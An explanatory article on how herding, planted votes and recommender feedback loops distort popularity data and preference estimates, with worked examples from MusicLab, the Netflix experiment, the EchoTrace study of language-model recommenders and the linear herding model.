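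Visible votes had some benefits. Workers spent 20% less time on the task, and those who read full stories clicked on 2.5 of them instead of 4.3. Showing the counts made votes more unequally distributed without significantly changing their correlation with the stories' appeal. When stories were in a fixed order, though, that correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect.

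### A single planted vote

Good items tend to attract high counts, but researchers can isolate the effect of the count itself by assigning votes at random. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor did this for five months on a news site resembling Reddit. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with an extra up-vote, an extra down-vote or neither.

One up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate the comment favourably, according to MIT News. If 5 viewers in 100 would normally have done so, this would raise the number to 6.6. The effect accumulated as more people voted, and the treated comments' final scores were 25% higher on average than those of untreated comments. A learner that used the scores as a measure of quality would have rated the treated comments as better, although they were chosen at random.

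A planted down-vote had no such lasting effect on the score. It attracted more down-votes, but *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that it attracted even more up-votes, so the net effect was slightly positive and not statistically significant. Aral calls this a correction effect. The sociologist Duncan Watts, one of MusicLab's creators, suggested to MIT News that the difference between up-votes and down-votes would make more sense if the site's users tended to be positive. A site with harsher users might correct false praise instead.

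Although the score of a comment with a planted down-vote recovered, the comment still ended up with extra up-votes and down-votes. A learner that used the individual votes could therefore misclassify it as unusually controversial.

The planted votes could have raised scores by changing who voted (selection bias) or what voters thought (influence distortion). Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could examine this because it observed the same users repeatedly. The planted votes drew attention and increased voting, but the team found little evidence that they attracted a different type of voter. However, the planted votes changed the proportion of up-votes within subgroups of users. Taylor concludes that changed opinions account for at least a significant part of the effect.

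The effect also varied by subject. MIT News reports that comments on politics, culture and society, and business showed positive herding, while those on economics, IT, fun and general news did not. Nobody has a firm explanation for this pattern, so using the 25% as an estimate for another site would be risky.

### When false popularity lasts

A false lead in MusicLab was harder to correct than a down-vote. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the songs' apparent popularity in a market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. A learner trained on a log from such a market might eventually identify the best songs, but it would be badly wrong about many of the others.

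Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, found much stronger correction. Participants answered seven questions, mostly about taste, such as which of two artworks they liked more. They could see how many earlier participants had picked each option. In one version, the less attractive option started with a false lead of about 110 to 10. After 3,500 people had chosen, that option had lost its majority on all seven questions.

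Van de Rijt's explanation is that many people follow the majority, but enough others choose what they think is best to reduce its lead. The smaller lead then encourages more people to go against the majority. This differs from the washing-machine cascade, where nobody with an ordinary signal has a reason to go against the majority.

Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, reanalysed van de Rijt's data and data from two other experiments to find out when this correction fails. For each pair of options, they estimated how the chance that the next person picks the less appealing one, A, depends on A's current share of choices. If A has 80% of past choices but gets only 60% of new ones, its share will fall. A can keep its majority only if, at some share above 50%, its share of new choices is at least as large as its current share.

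People turned out to be especially sensitive to which option was ahead, even by a little. Suppose that when songs A and B are equally popular, 45% of people choose A and 55% choose B. The difference in appeal, d, is then 0.10. Suppose also that A's chance of being chosen jumps from 35% to 55% when it moves from just behind B to just ahead. The size of this jump, M, is 0.20. Once A is ahead, it gets more than half of the new choices and can stay ahead indefinitely. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that this is always possible if M is greater than d, and that its probability is at least

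2(M − d)(1 − d) / [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M].

In this example, the worse song, A, has at least a 13% chance of keeping its majority in the long run. If the jump were only from 42% to 48%, and larger leads had no further effect, A would always lose its majority eventually.

The rule fitted the experiments well. The estimated jump was larger than the difference in appeal for 29 questions, and in 28 of these the less appealing option finished with a majority in at least one world. This happened in only 5 of the 26 questions where the jump was smaller. Gelastopoulos and colleagues mostly used the same data to estimate the jumps and to test the rule, although a more limited test on separate data gave moderate support. Some worlds had only 100 participants, so a few of the wrong majorities might have disappeared with more people.

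The jump tended to be larger when people were unsure of the answer. It was particularly large for geometry questions, smaller for visual puzzles, and apparently smaller for matters of taste too. The type of cue may also matter. In an experiment by Macy and colleagues, participants learned whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to support a political statement, but not by how much. For 19 of the 20 statements, the party less inclined to support the statement became its stronger supporter in at least one world. A cue that names only the leader, such as a bestseller badge with no sales figure, doesn't show when the lead is shrinking, so people have less reason to abandon the leader.

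Correction restores the right winner, but the shares can still be wrong. In the example where A's chance jumps from 42% to 48%, A settles at 42% of choices, although 45% of people would choose it if neither song were ahead. Under the logit rule, the 42% share implies a utility gap of 0.32 in B's favour, while the true gap is 0.20. A learner would rank the songs correctly but overestimate the difference between them by about 60%.

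MusicLab and van de Rijt's experiment both mainly concerned taste, yet false popularity lasted much longer for most songs in MusicLab. A likely reason is that van de Rijt's participants had only two options, so anyone who preferred the less popular one could easily choose it. In MusicLab, a good song near the bottom of the column had few listeners and so few chances to be downloaded. Outcomes were less unpredictable among people who played more songs, which fits this explanation, although those people also differed in other ways.

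People are therefore most likely to correct an undeserved lead when they examine the alternatives, can judge them for themselves and see a clear difference in quality. Correction is least reliable for similar options, for questions people can't answer confidently, and in long lists where popularity determines what people notice. Gelastopoulos and colleagues point out that no general mathematical theory yet covers more than two options when both counts and rankings influence choices. Predicting which songs in a ranked MusicLab world could keep an undeserved lead would require such a theory.

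## How recommenders that retrain on their own data add to the concentration

MusicLab's ranked column followed a fixed rule that put the most downloaded song at the top. Many large services instead use a recommender, a model trained on past choices to estimate what each user will choose. The model scores every item for each user, and the service shows the user the items with the highest scores and logs what the user picks. A day or a month later, the service retrains the model on the longer log, which includes choices that the model's earlier lists helped to produce, and repeats the process.

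This popularity feedback loop can run even if nobody herds. If a service hid every play count, average rating and bestseller badge, and users judged each item for themselves, they would still choose only from what they saw. The items with the most exposure would therefore tend to collect the most choices and get the highest scores after the next retraining.

### A lead that comes only from exposure

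Suppose that listeners like songs A and B equally and choose each one half the times they see it. In the first week, the service happens to show A 12 times and B 8 times, so A leads by 6 choices to 4. The recommender ranks songs by their number of choices and gives A 90 of the next 100 showings. On average, the log then looks like this:

| | Showings of A | Choices of A | Showings of B | Choices of B |
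|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 12 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| After retraining | 90 | 45 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 102 | 51 | 18 | 9 |

A's share of all choices has risen from 60% to 85%. A learner that applies the logit rule to these totals, as if every listener had compared the two songs, raises its estimate of the utility gap from 0.4 to 1.7, though the true gap is still zero. A's lead could even hide a real preference for B. If listeners chose B 60% of the time after retraining, B would gain 6 choices instead of 5, and A would still lead by 51 to 10.

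How fast the lead grows depends on how strongly the ranking favours the leader. If the service showed each song in proportion to its past choices, A would get 60 of the next 100 showings and the expected totals would be 36 to 24. On average, A would keep its undeserved 60% share but not increase it. If the service showed only the leader, the expected totals would be 56 to 4 and B would never be shown again. A recommender that fills a short list with the highest-scoring songs can come close to this second case.

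Dividing choices by showings removes the error in this example, because 51/102 and 9/18 are both 50%. It has the same drawbacks as using download rates in MusicLab: the learner needs a record of showings, the rate for the less exposed song is noisier, and the two songs may have had different audiences.

Dividing choices by showings gives no estimate for a third song, C, that the service has never shown, because both counts are zero. More refined corrections, such as propensity weighting and adjustments for an item's position, have the same gap. If the model treats C's lack of choices as a lack of appeal, C stays hidden and the log never contains the evidence that would correct the mistake. Items that a service rarely shows can get stuck in much the same way. However, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that a temporary boost on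 a short-video platform could change recommendations for weeks afterwards.

### Concentration when users choose at random

The effects of the retraining loop and herding are hard to separate on real services, because users see popularity cues as well as recommendations. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, separated them by simulating users with no preferences among the items recommended to them. In each round, every user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random with equal probability, and rated it, usually close to four stars out of five. The simulation added the ratings to the data, retrained the algorithm and repeated the process for about 50 rounds.

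In simulations of eight personalised algorithms on four datasets of films, music and consumer products, recommendations became more concentrated over time in almost every case. On data from the review site Epinions, 8,485 users each chose one item per round from a catalogue of 8,462, so random recommendations would have raised the number of times an item had been chosen by about one per round. The average count for the items that the algorithms recommended rose much faster. Social proof and a preference for the top of the list cannot explain this, because the simulation included neither.

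The choice of algorithm made a large difference. BPRMF, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and learns to rank chosen items above unchosen ones, strongly reinforced popularity on Epinions. iALS, from the same family, recommended much less popular items on average and was the most accurate in the long run, but it left much of the catalogue out of everyone's lists and almost never recommended items with very low popularity. One neural model spread recommendations more widely over time on the smallest dataset. Accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how strongly an algorithm will concentrate demand.

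### More variety for each user, less overall

Researchers studied these loops long before the current algorithms existed. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) showed that classic recommenders can concentrate total consumption because they favour popular products, according to Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) credit later simulations by Chaney and colleagues (2018) and Mansoury and colleagues (2020) with showing how small initial biases grow into large imbalances as users and algorithms adapt to each other.

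The paradox in that title is that recommendations can make each person's consumption more varied while making everyone's combined consumption less varied. Suppose three listeners each play a different favourite song ten times a week, and a recommender then leads each of them to switch half their plays to the same fourth song. Each listener hears two songs instead of one, but the fourth song gets 15 of the 30 plays, whereas no song previously had more than 10.

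Barlacchi and colleagues had already found this pattern when they simulated Amazon purchases in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025). Medium and heavy buyers accounted for most of the added variety. For the 2026 paper, they added music and examined how consumption changed over time as well as the final result.

They started from two sets of real records. One contained the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people across 1,448 items, which seem to be product categories, such as coffee, rather than individual products. The other contained the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists. They trained eight recommenders on the first months of data, then simulated two years of choices, retraining the recommenders every month. On each simulated day, users chose as many items as they had in reality.

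The main setting was the adoption rate, the probability that a user takes the next item from the recommender's list of 20 instead of choosing without it. Barlacchi and colleagues compared rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, both across all purchases or plays and within each user's history.

On Amazon, higher adoption generally concentrated total demand. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the overall Gini coefficient at the end of the two years was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everyone always did. Users also became more alike, with the average overlap between two users' sets of items more than doubling under SpectralCF and two other models. In a sample of items, raising adoption from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced purchases of every other item, by as much as 86%.

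On Last.fm, total demand changed much less, and for most models it was most concentrated at intermediate adoption rates. The overlap between users rose by 15% at most. Top artists gained almost no new listeners, and most of their extra plays came from people who already listened to them.

Catalogue coverage, the share of items a model recommends to at least one user, would have identified the models that later caused the most concentration on Amazon if it had been checked before the simulation. In the initial accuracy test, SpectralCF covered only 1.7% of the Amazon catalogue, or about 25 items. The other two models with the sharpest rise in concentration covered 4% and 7%, while the remaining five covered between 39% and 71%. On Last.fm, SpectralCF covered 57% of the catalogue and left the distribution of listeners across artists almost unchanged, so the same algorithm can concentrate demand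 heavily in one market and hardly at all in another. The most accurate model on Amazon also had the highest coverage, so accuracy there did not require low coverage.

Higher adoption generally made each user's consumption more even, slightly on Amazon and sharply on Last.fm. This is probably because simulated users often returned to old favourites when they chose for themselves, and recommendations drew them away from these. Yet each user's consumption became steadily less even over the two years at every adoption rate, although it started more even at higher rates. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that a comparison at a single date gives a false impression of growing variety.

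### How the assumptions shape these results

The decline over time is weaker evidence against recommenders than it seems. It occurred at every adoption rate, and the tested rates included zero, where nobody followed recommendations. At least part of it must therefore come from how the simulated users chose for themselves. Of the items these users considered, 40% were globally popular, 40% were the user's own past favourites and only 20% were random items new to them. The utility of an item also rose with its popularity:

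V = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + random noise

Here s is the item's popularity, G is the Gini coefficient of the user's own history, c is the user's average number of interactions, and λ sets a small bonus for rare items. The probability that a user chooses an item is proportional to e^(V/τ), where τ controls how random choices are. If G is 0.5 and τ is 1, then ignoring the noise and the rarity bonus, an item with 99 past purchases is about twice as likely to be chosen as one with 24. As a user's history becomes less even, G rises and popular items attract that user more, which creates a second feedback loop even without a recommender.

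Barlacchi and colleagues describe these unaided choices as reflecting intrinsic preference, but popularity affects the choices, so they aren't independent preferences. If real people's unaided choices depend less on popularity than the simulation assumes, recommendations would probably concentrate demand more than they do in the simulation.

The Gini coefficient is also an odd measure of individual variety, because it covers only the items a user has already consumed. Someone who plays two artists 50 times each gets a coefficient of 0, the most even score possible. Someone who plays one artist 55 times and nine others 5 times each gets 0.45, despite hearing five times as many artists. The coefficient also tends to rise as a history grows. A customer who has bought ten things once each has a perfectly even record until she buys one of them again. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge a related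 problem with SpectralCF on Last.fm, where histories became more even because users redistributed plays among familiar artists.

The simulation by Holzleitner and colleagues has no built-in preference for popular items, but its simulated users choose at random and can't reject a bad recommendation. A real user who dislikes every popular item on a list can search for something else or leave, and either response would weaken the feedback loop. The overall rise in concentration is more convincing than either simulation's exact figures, because both simulations show it despite modeling users very differently.

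### Field experiments

Experiments on real services observe real users instead of simulating them, though they usually run for weeks or months rather than simulated years. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) ran one at a large North American retailer. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reports that two recommenders in this experiment made individual customers' purchases more varied but total sales more concentrated. Both used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar histories. A list of each customer's recently viewed products also concentrated total sales, but did not affect individual variety. The list used only the customer's own history, so it may have concentrated sales by reminding people of popular products they had already found.

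*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, tested personalised recommendations in an experiment on the audio service Spotify. Aridor and colleagues cite it as evidence that personalisation can spread total consumption across more products, while Barlacchi and colleagues cite it for a fall in the variety of what individual listeners consumed. This is the reverse of the pattern at the retailer. One possible reason is that the Spotify experiment, as Aridor and colleagues describe it, compared personalised recommendations with a non-personalised alternative. If everyone would otherwise see the same list, personal recommendations can easily spread demand.

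The largest recent test comes from Netflix, where the recommender drives about 80% of viewing. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked there, analysed a 60-day experiment in early 2025 with 8.56 million subscribers. One group kept the recommender as it was before the test, and the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all titles. With the improved system, the index was 5.7% lower for recommendations and 1.2% lower for plays.

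Recommendations and plays moved from the top 5% of titles mainly to those between the top 5% and the median. The less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. Subscribers also watched for 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more distinct titles, so they wanted at least some of the titles that replaced the hits.

Aridor and colleagues model a recommender that falls back on popular titles when it has too little information about a user's taste. Suppose 50% of users would most enjoy a hit, 30% a moderately popular film and 20% an obscure one. The recommender correctly identifies 60% of the second group and 20% of the third, and shows the hit to everyone else. The hit then gets 78% of recommendations, although only half the users like it best. If better algorithms raise those rates to 80% and 25%, the hit's share falls to 71%. The moderately popular film gains 6 percentage points and the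 obscure one only 1, because few people want the obscure film and the system still has little data about it.

This finding is consistent with Lee and Hosanagar's, because introducing a recommender can concentrate demand and improving it can then undo some of the concentration. The Netflix experiment compared two versions of a mature system, so it can't show whether viewing would be more or less concentrated without any recommender. Such experiments can also miss part of the feedback loop. If a service trains one model on choices from both groups, one group's recommendations eventually affect the other group too, so the difference between the groups understates the effects of the recommendations.

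Someone judging a dataset therefore learns little about the size of the distortion from knowing that a recommender was present. The direction and size of the effect depend on the algorithm, the catalogue and what people would have seen without the recommender. Even when the effect on total concentration is small, the error for a particular title can be large, especially if the system has rarely shown it.

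### Recommenders built on language models

A language model can add choices that nobody made to the training data, which in the loops described so far recorded real choices. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) tested three ways of using a language model in recommendation. In the first, the model reads a user's history, guesses which of two unused items the user would prefer, and adds the guess to the training data as if it were a choice. In the second, it writes a profile of each user and item, which a conventional recommender then uses. In the third, it generates the recommendations itself.

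One simulation covered five periods, using data on films, books and local businesses. After each period, it treated recommended items as consumed, added them to the log and retrained the system. On the film data, 93% of the occupations inferred in the generated profiles didn't match the recorded ones, and the model labelled many users as film critics, an occupation that doesn't appear in the dataset. It also got 25% of users' genders wrong. When a language model generated recommendations directly, 4% to 13% of the titles it produced weren't in the catalogue.

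An invented title should do limited damage on a real service, because nobody can play a film that doesn't exist. A wrong user profile is harder to notice, because it can lead the system to recommend films that do exist. If the user watches one, the log contains a real choice that seems to confirm the profile.

On all three datasets, adding guessed choices or written profiles made recommendations favour popular items more than users' real choices did. Generating recommendations directly left this bias about the same or slightly reduced it, possibly because invented titles made the lists look more varied. The bias towards popular items kept growing over the five periods, while many other errors persisted without growing much. For example, the share of wrong occupations stayed above 93%, and the share of film users the model labelled male rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%.

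The system that generated recommendations directly also came to rely heavily on its own earlier output. Park and colleagues checked which item in each user's history received the most attention, a measure of how heavily the model weights each part of its input. For 86% to 92% of users, it was an item that the simulation had added from an earlier recommendation. The system's internal representations of users split into two groups that moved further apart over time, although users in the two groups had almost identical tastes in genre. A conventional recommender showed little or no such split. Attention is an imperfect guide to what determines a model's output, but both results suggest that the system was learning distinctions that didn't come from users' real preferences.

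These results come from a stress test in which users accepted every recommendation. When Park and colleagues replaced half of the added items with ones that users had actually consumed, the biases and errors remained but were generally weaker. The share of users for whom an earlier recommendation received the most attention fell to between 45% and 65%. On the film data, the share of users' real choices that the system recommended rose by 24% over the five periods, whereas it had fallen by up to 6% when all the added data came from recommendations.

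The main tests used GPT-4o and OPT-6.7B, which are old models, so the error rates may not apply to current systems. Park and colleagues found similar kinds of errors when they used two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B, to generate the profiles and guess choices. A service can limit the damage by labelling every generated record, so that a model trained on the data later can distinguish guesses from people's choices. But labels can't identify which real choices a user made only because a wrong profile put the item on the screen.

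## How large the error in estimated preferences can be

A service with a million ratings of a film may still have a poor estimate of how many people like it. The size of the error depends mainly on how much weight viewers give their own opinions. The linear herding model, which Knyazev and Oosterhuis simplified from earlier work by Hong Xie and Mingze Zhong, represents this weight with a single number, λ, and we can calculate its effect on the error exactly.

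### The linear herding model

Suppose viewers rate a film one after another with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A share p of them would independently give it a thumbs up. The first viewer judges alone. For every later viewer,

P(thumbs up) = λp + (1 − λ) × (share of thumbs up so far).

Equivalently, each viewer gives an independent rating with probability λ and otherwise copies a rating picked at random from the log. Nobody herds if λ is 1, and everyone repeats the first rating if λ is 0. Suppose p is 60%, λ is 0.1 and 8 of the first 10 ratings are thumbs up. The eleventh viewer then gives a thumbs up with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 78%.

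The share of thumbs up is an unbiased estimator of p. The first rating is a thumbs up with probability p. If the share after n − 1 ratings averages p over many reruns, the nth rating is a thumbs up with average probability λp + (1 − λ)p = p, so the share after n ratings also averages p. This holds even if λ varies between viewers.

Within a single history, however, an early error can last a long time. If the share is off by e after n − 1 ratings, the nth rating will be off by (1 − λ)e on average. The expected error in the new share is therefore

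((n − 1)e + (1 − λ)e) / n = (1 − λ/n)e.

In the example above, the share was 20 percentage points too high after 10 ratings. Without herding, later ratings would reduce this error to an average of 2 points after 100 ratings and 0.02 after 10,000. With λ at 0.1, the error would still average 16 points after 100 ratings, 10 after 10,000 and 6 after a million.

### How fast the typical error falls

Every rating also adds a new random error. The ith rating moves the share up or down by roughly √(p(1 − p))/i. By the time there are n ratings, repeated multiplication by 1 − λ/k has reduced that movement by a factor of about (i/n)^λ. The random errors are uncorrelated, so their squares add up:

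variance ≈ p(1 − p) × n^(−2λ) × Σ i^(2λ − 2), with i running from 1 to n.

If λ is below one half, the sum approaches a fixed number as n grows, and the typical error falls in proportion to n^(−λ). A learner then needs 2^(1/λ) times as much data to halve the error, which is about 10 times as much at λ = 0.3 and 1,024 times at λ = 0.1, compared with 4 times when people choose independently.

If λ is above one half, the sum keeps growing, and the variance approaches p(1 − p)/((2λ − 1)n). The error then falls as 1/√n, as it does without herding, but reaching a given accuracy takes 1/(2λ − 1) times as much data, which is twice as much at λ = 0.75 and five times as much at λ = 0.6. If λ is exactly one half, the error falls as √(log n / n).

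Kubota and Takei (2019), in *Gaussian fluctuation for superdiffusive elephant random walks*, prove these rates for an equivalent process, in which a walker with a perfect memory sometimes repeats a random earlier step. The exact variance formula given by Knyazev and Oosterhuis yields the following typical errors, in percentage points, for a film that 60% of people like:

| Own-preference weight λ | 100 ratings | 10,000 ratings | 1,000,000 ratings |
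|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no herding) | 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 23 | 14 |

At λ = 0.1, the share of thumbs up among a million ratings is about as accurate as a survey of 12 people who judged alone. A learner that assumes the ratings are independent would estimate a typical error of 0.05 percentage points, which is nearly 300 times too small.

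When λ is below one half, the error multiplied by n^λ settles at a random value that depends on the history. The share therefore tends to approach the truth slowly from one side. A graph of the share over time wouldn't reveal the error, because it looks almost flat long before the share is accurate. *Strong limit theorems for step-reinforced random walks* (2023) describes a more general version of this result, proved by Bertoin, that also covers star ratings if people copy them in the same way.

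Knyazev and Oosterhuis simulated an item that 40% of people like. λ started at 1 and fell as ratings accumulated, to 0.6 under weak herding and 0.1 under strong herding. The middle 90% of 1,000 simulated histories came within 5 percentage points of the true 40% after fewer than 300 ratings without herding, more than 1,000 with weak herding and more than a million with strong herding. Coming within 1 point took about 8,000 ratings without herding and more than 33,000 with weak herding.

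Early influence also lasts in real ratings. *When Sheep Shop* reports that the effect of the first rating in the beer data was still noticeable after 20 or more ratings. This result doesn't give the value of λ, which a learner has to estimate before applying any of these figures to its own data.

### When the error never disappears

Every row in the table eventually reaches zero. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* that the average converges to the truth as long as λ stays above some fixed positive level. They also prove that a finite number of fake ratings doesn't change the limit, and conclude that a platform needn't worry about them.

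That conclusion is too optimistic when λ is small. Suppose a film that 60% of people like starts with 50 fake thumbs up, so its share of thumbs up is 40 points too high. If λ is 0.1, the share will still be about 25 points too high on average after 5,000 ratings. Without herding, it would be 0.4 points too high. Xie and colleagues themselves prove that both herding and fake ratings slow convergence.

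The weight λ that people give to their own opinions may also fall as the crowd grows. Knyazev and Oosterhuis cite several studies in which larger groups had more influence. They prove that the share of thumbs up is inconsistent if λ falls so fast that the sum of its squares stays finite. For example, if the nth viewer has λ = 1/n, the squares add up to 1.64. The factors 1 − λ/n become 1 − 1/n², and their product from the second viewer onwards approaches one half, so half of the first viewer's error remains forever. If 60% of people like a film, the share of thumbs up ends at 80% on average when the first viewer gives a thumbs up and at 30% when the first viewer gives a thumbs down.

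The average is always inconsistent when the sum of λ² is finite, but it can also be inconsistent when that sum is infinite. An intermediate step in the proof shows that consistency also requires the sum of λ/n to be infinite. If λ is 1/√n, the sum of λ² is infinite but the sum of λ/n is finite, so the average still doesn't converge.

### Is herding a bias?

Xie and colleagues call a rating biased if it differs from the user's own opinion, so herding biases ratings by their definition. Knyazev and Oosterhuis object that ratings in the linear model are statistically unbiased, and prefer to describe herding as a problem of consistency and slow convergence.

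Both sides agree that if 8 of the first 10 ratings in a single history are thumbs up, the next rating has a 78% chance of being favourable, although only 60% of people like the film. Knyazev and Oosterhuis call this conditional bias, because it depends on the average already being wrong. They accept that the disagreement is mostly about terminology, provided that people distinguish the two meanings of "bias".

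The distinction determines which remedies can work. If a bathroom scale always reads 2 kg too high, its owner can subtract 2 kg. A similar correction isn't possible for a learner with only one history of a film's ratings, because that history doesn't show whether the early ratings were too high or too low. If only 4 of the first 10 had been thumbs up, the next rating would have been 18 points too low instead of too high.

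Errors that go in both directions cancel out when the learner averages over many films. If a service has 1,000 comedies and each one's ratings develop separately, the learner can estimate the average approval of comedies quite accurately. Ranking the comedies is much harder. Suppose 60% of people like each comedy, λ is 0.1 and each has 10,000 ratings. The typical error is then 23 points, so the top of the ranking will be full of films that score above 80% because their early ratings happened to be favorable, and the learner will recommend them.

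Knyazev and Oosterhuis also consider the view that herding changes people's real preferences. Someone may enjoy a film more because others praised it, and rate it honestly. They warn that this view could discourage people from correcting the data, even though recommendation requires knowing whether a high rating came from the film or from its reputation.

### When the average is biased

The proof that the average is unbiased assumes that praise and criticism have equal influence. In the experiment with planted votes, an extra up-vote raised a comment's final score, but other users offset an extra down-vote. When influence is unequal in this way, the average is biased even by the statistical definition.

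If 60% of people like a film, the second viewer has λ = 0.8, and influence is symmetrical, then a thumbs up from the first viewer raises the second viewer's chance of giving one to 68%, and a thumbs down lowers it to 48%. The average over reruns is 0.6 × 68% + 0.4 × 48% = 60%. If the second viewer ignores a thumbs down, the average becomes 0.6 × 68% + 0.4 × 60% = 64.8%. Averaging over separate histories, as the MusicLab researchers could, doesn't remove this error, because it is in the same direction in every history. If later viewers behave like the second one, the average still converges to 60%, but it is biased upwards at every sample size.

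The average can also settle at the wrong value if people react strongly to which option is ahead. In an earlier example, 45% of people would choose a song if neither song were ahead, but its share settled at 42%. In the linear model, the share always moves towards p on average, so it can't settle anywhere else while λ stays above a fixed positive level.

The order in which people arrive can also cause bias. The model assumes that early and late viewers have the same tastes, but Knyazev and Oosterhuis point out that fans may be more likely to enjoy an item and to rate it early. The fans' high ratings would then influence later viewers in every rerun.

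### Hidden minorities and untried options

Herding can hide a minority's tastes even when the estimated population average is right. Suppose 80% of listeners prefer pop to jazz and the other 20% prefer jazz. Without herding, each listener would always choose the genre they prefer. If everyone instead follows the linear model with λ = 0.25, with each person's own preference in place of p, pop's overall share still converges to 80%, but jazz fans then choose pop with probability 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%.

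A learner that estimates each person's preferences separately would estimate that jazz fans mildly prefer pop. A thousand choices by the same jazz fan would only strengthen the evidence for this wrong estimate, because she does choose pop 60% of the time in the long run. Correcting the error requires knowing how much weight she gives to other people's choices, or observing some choices she made without seeing theirs. The error is a serious problem for personalised recommendations, which depend much more on what each person likes than on the overall average.

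More visitors also can't improve the estimate for an option that nobody tries. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, study when this happens. In their model, a product's quality is either 0 or 1. Customers know part of their taste for it before they buy, and they use earlier reviews to estimate the probability that its quality is 1. Assuming that the part of her taste she discovers later averages zero, a customer buys if the part she already knows plus this probability is at least the price.

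Suppose the price is 1.2 and the keenest customers have a taste of 1. They stop buying once the estimated probability of high quality falls below 20%, so no further reviews arrive, and a good product that got a few unlucky reviews keeps its bad reputation forever. If the price were below 1, the keenest customers would buy even when the reviews were terrible. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that customers who see the full history will then eventually learn the product's true quality.

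### Learning from who chose

That positive result holds even though the customers who leave reviews aren't a representative sample. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example of a free product with quality 0, where customers' tastes are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Customers leave a positive review if quality plus taste is at least 0. If almost everyone believes the product is good, almost everyone takes it, and about half the reviews are positive. If almost everyone believes it is bad, only people with a positive taste for it take it, and all the reviews are positive. A learner that averaged the reviews would therefore rate the product much higher when its reputation was bad.

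The customers in the model avoid this mistake because they know how tastes vary and can work out what each earlier customer believed when she bought. When a product has a bad reputation, they expect most of its buyers to be enthusiasts, so they give less weight to those buyers' praise. Customers base their reviews only on their own experience, so herding in reviews can't occur in the model. The result therefore shows how to overcome selection bias but doesn't cover influence distortion.

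Learning is also fast. The probability that customers give to the wrong quality falls exponentially, at a rate equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easy it is to tell two probability distributions apart:

D = Σ μᵢ log(μᵢ/νᵢ).

Here μᵢ is the probability of response i given the product's true quality, and νᵢ is its probability given the other quality. Suppose everyone buys and leaves a review, and 80% of reviews are positive if the product is good but only 50% if it is bad. For a good product, D = 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19. After 100 reviews, the probability assigned to low quality will typically be a few in a billion.

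This speed isn't directly comparable with the slow rates in the linear herding model, because telling 80% from 50% is much easier than finding the exact share of people who like a product. The error in telling the two apart would also fall exponentially if people voted independently. Still, the result shows that selection needn't make learning slow if the learner models it correctly.

The learner also needs enough detail about past reviews. Customers who see only the share of positive reviews can't tell what earlier buyers believed, but they can sometimes still work out a product's quality. Suppose a bad product could get 50% to 70% positive reviews, depending on its reputation, and a good one 75% to 90%. Customers could then tell the two apart by the share. If the range for a bad product extended to 80%, a share of 78% could come from either. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a gap between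 the ranges is sufficient for customers to learn the quality. *Fast and Slow Learning From Reviews*, an earlier version of the work by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, shows that the same customers can learn very quickly or very slowly, depending on how the site reports reviews. A learner should therefore keep the order of the reviews and a record of what each customer saw, not only the final average.

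### Users with private information

*Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2017) studies a similar problem with many competing items. A traveller choosing a hotel sees a score for each one and adds what she knows about her own tastes, such as a love of the waterfront. She picks the hotel with the highest total and then rates her stay. The platform uses her rating to update the hotel's score without seeing her private tastes.

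Average ratings are misleading here because the top-ranked hotel attracts many people who have no special reason to like it, while lower-ranked hotels attract mainly enthusiasts. Suppose there are 100 hotels, and each has a 2% chance of suiting a given traveller especially well, which adds 1 to her rating. About 13% of travellers find no such hotel and choose the top-ranked one. Only about 13% of all those who choose the top-ranked hotel get the extra 1, while everyone who chooses a lower-ranked hotel gets it. If the top hotel has a quality of 0.9 and another has 0.1, their average ratings will be about 1.03 and 1.10, so the much better hotel will lose the top place.

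Chen, Li and Talluri (2019), in *Reviews and Self-selection Bias with Operational Implications*, also find that self-selection raises ratings most for niche products.

Schmit and Riquelme prove that, if the best two items are close enough in quality, a platform that relies on average ratings will keep misleading a constant fraction of users, however much data it collects. The same is true of standard algorithms that deliberately try out items of uncertain quality, because their scores converge to the misleading averages.

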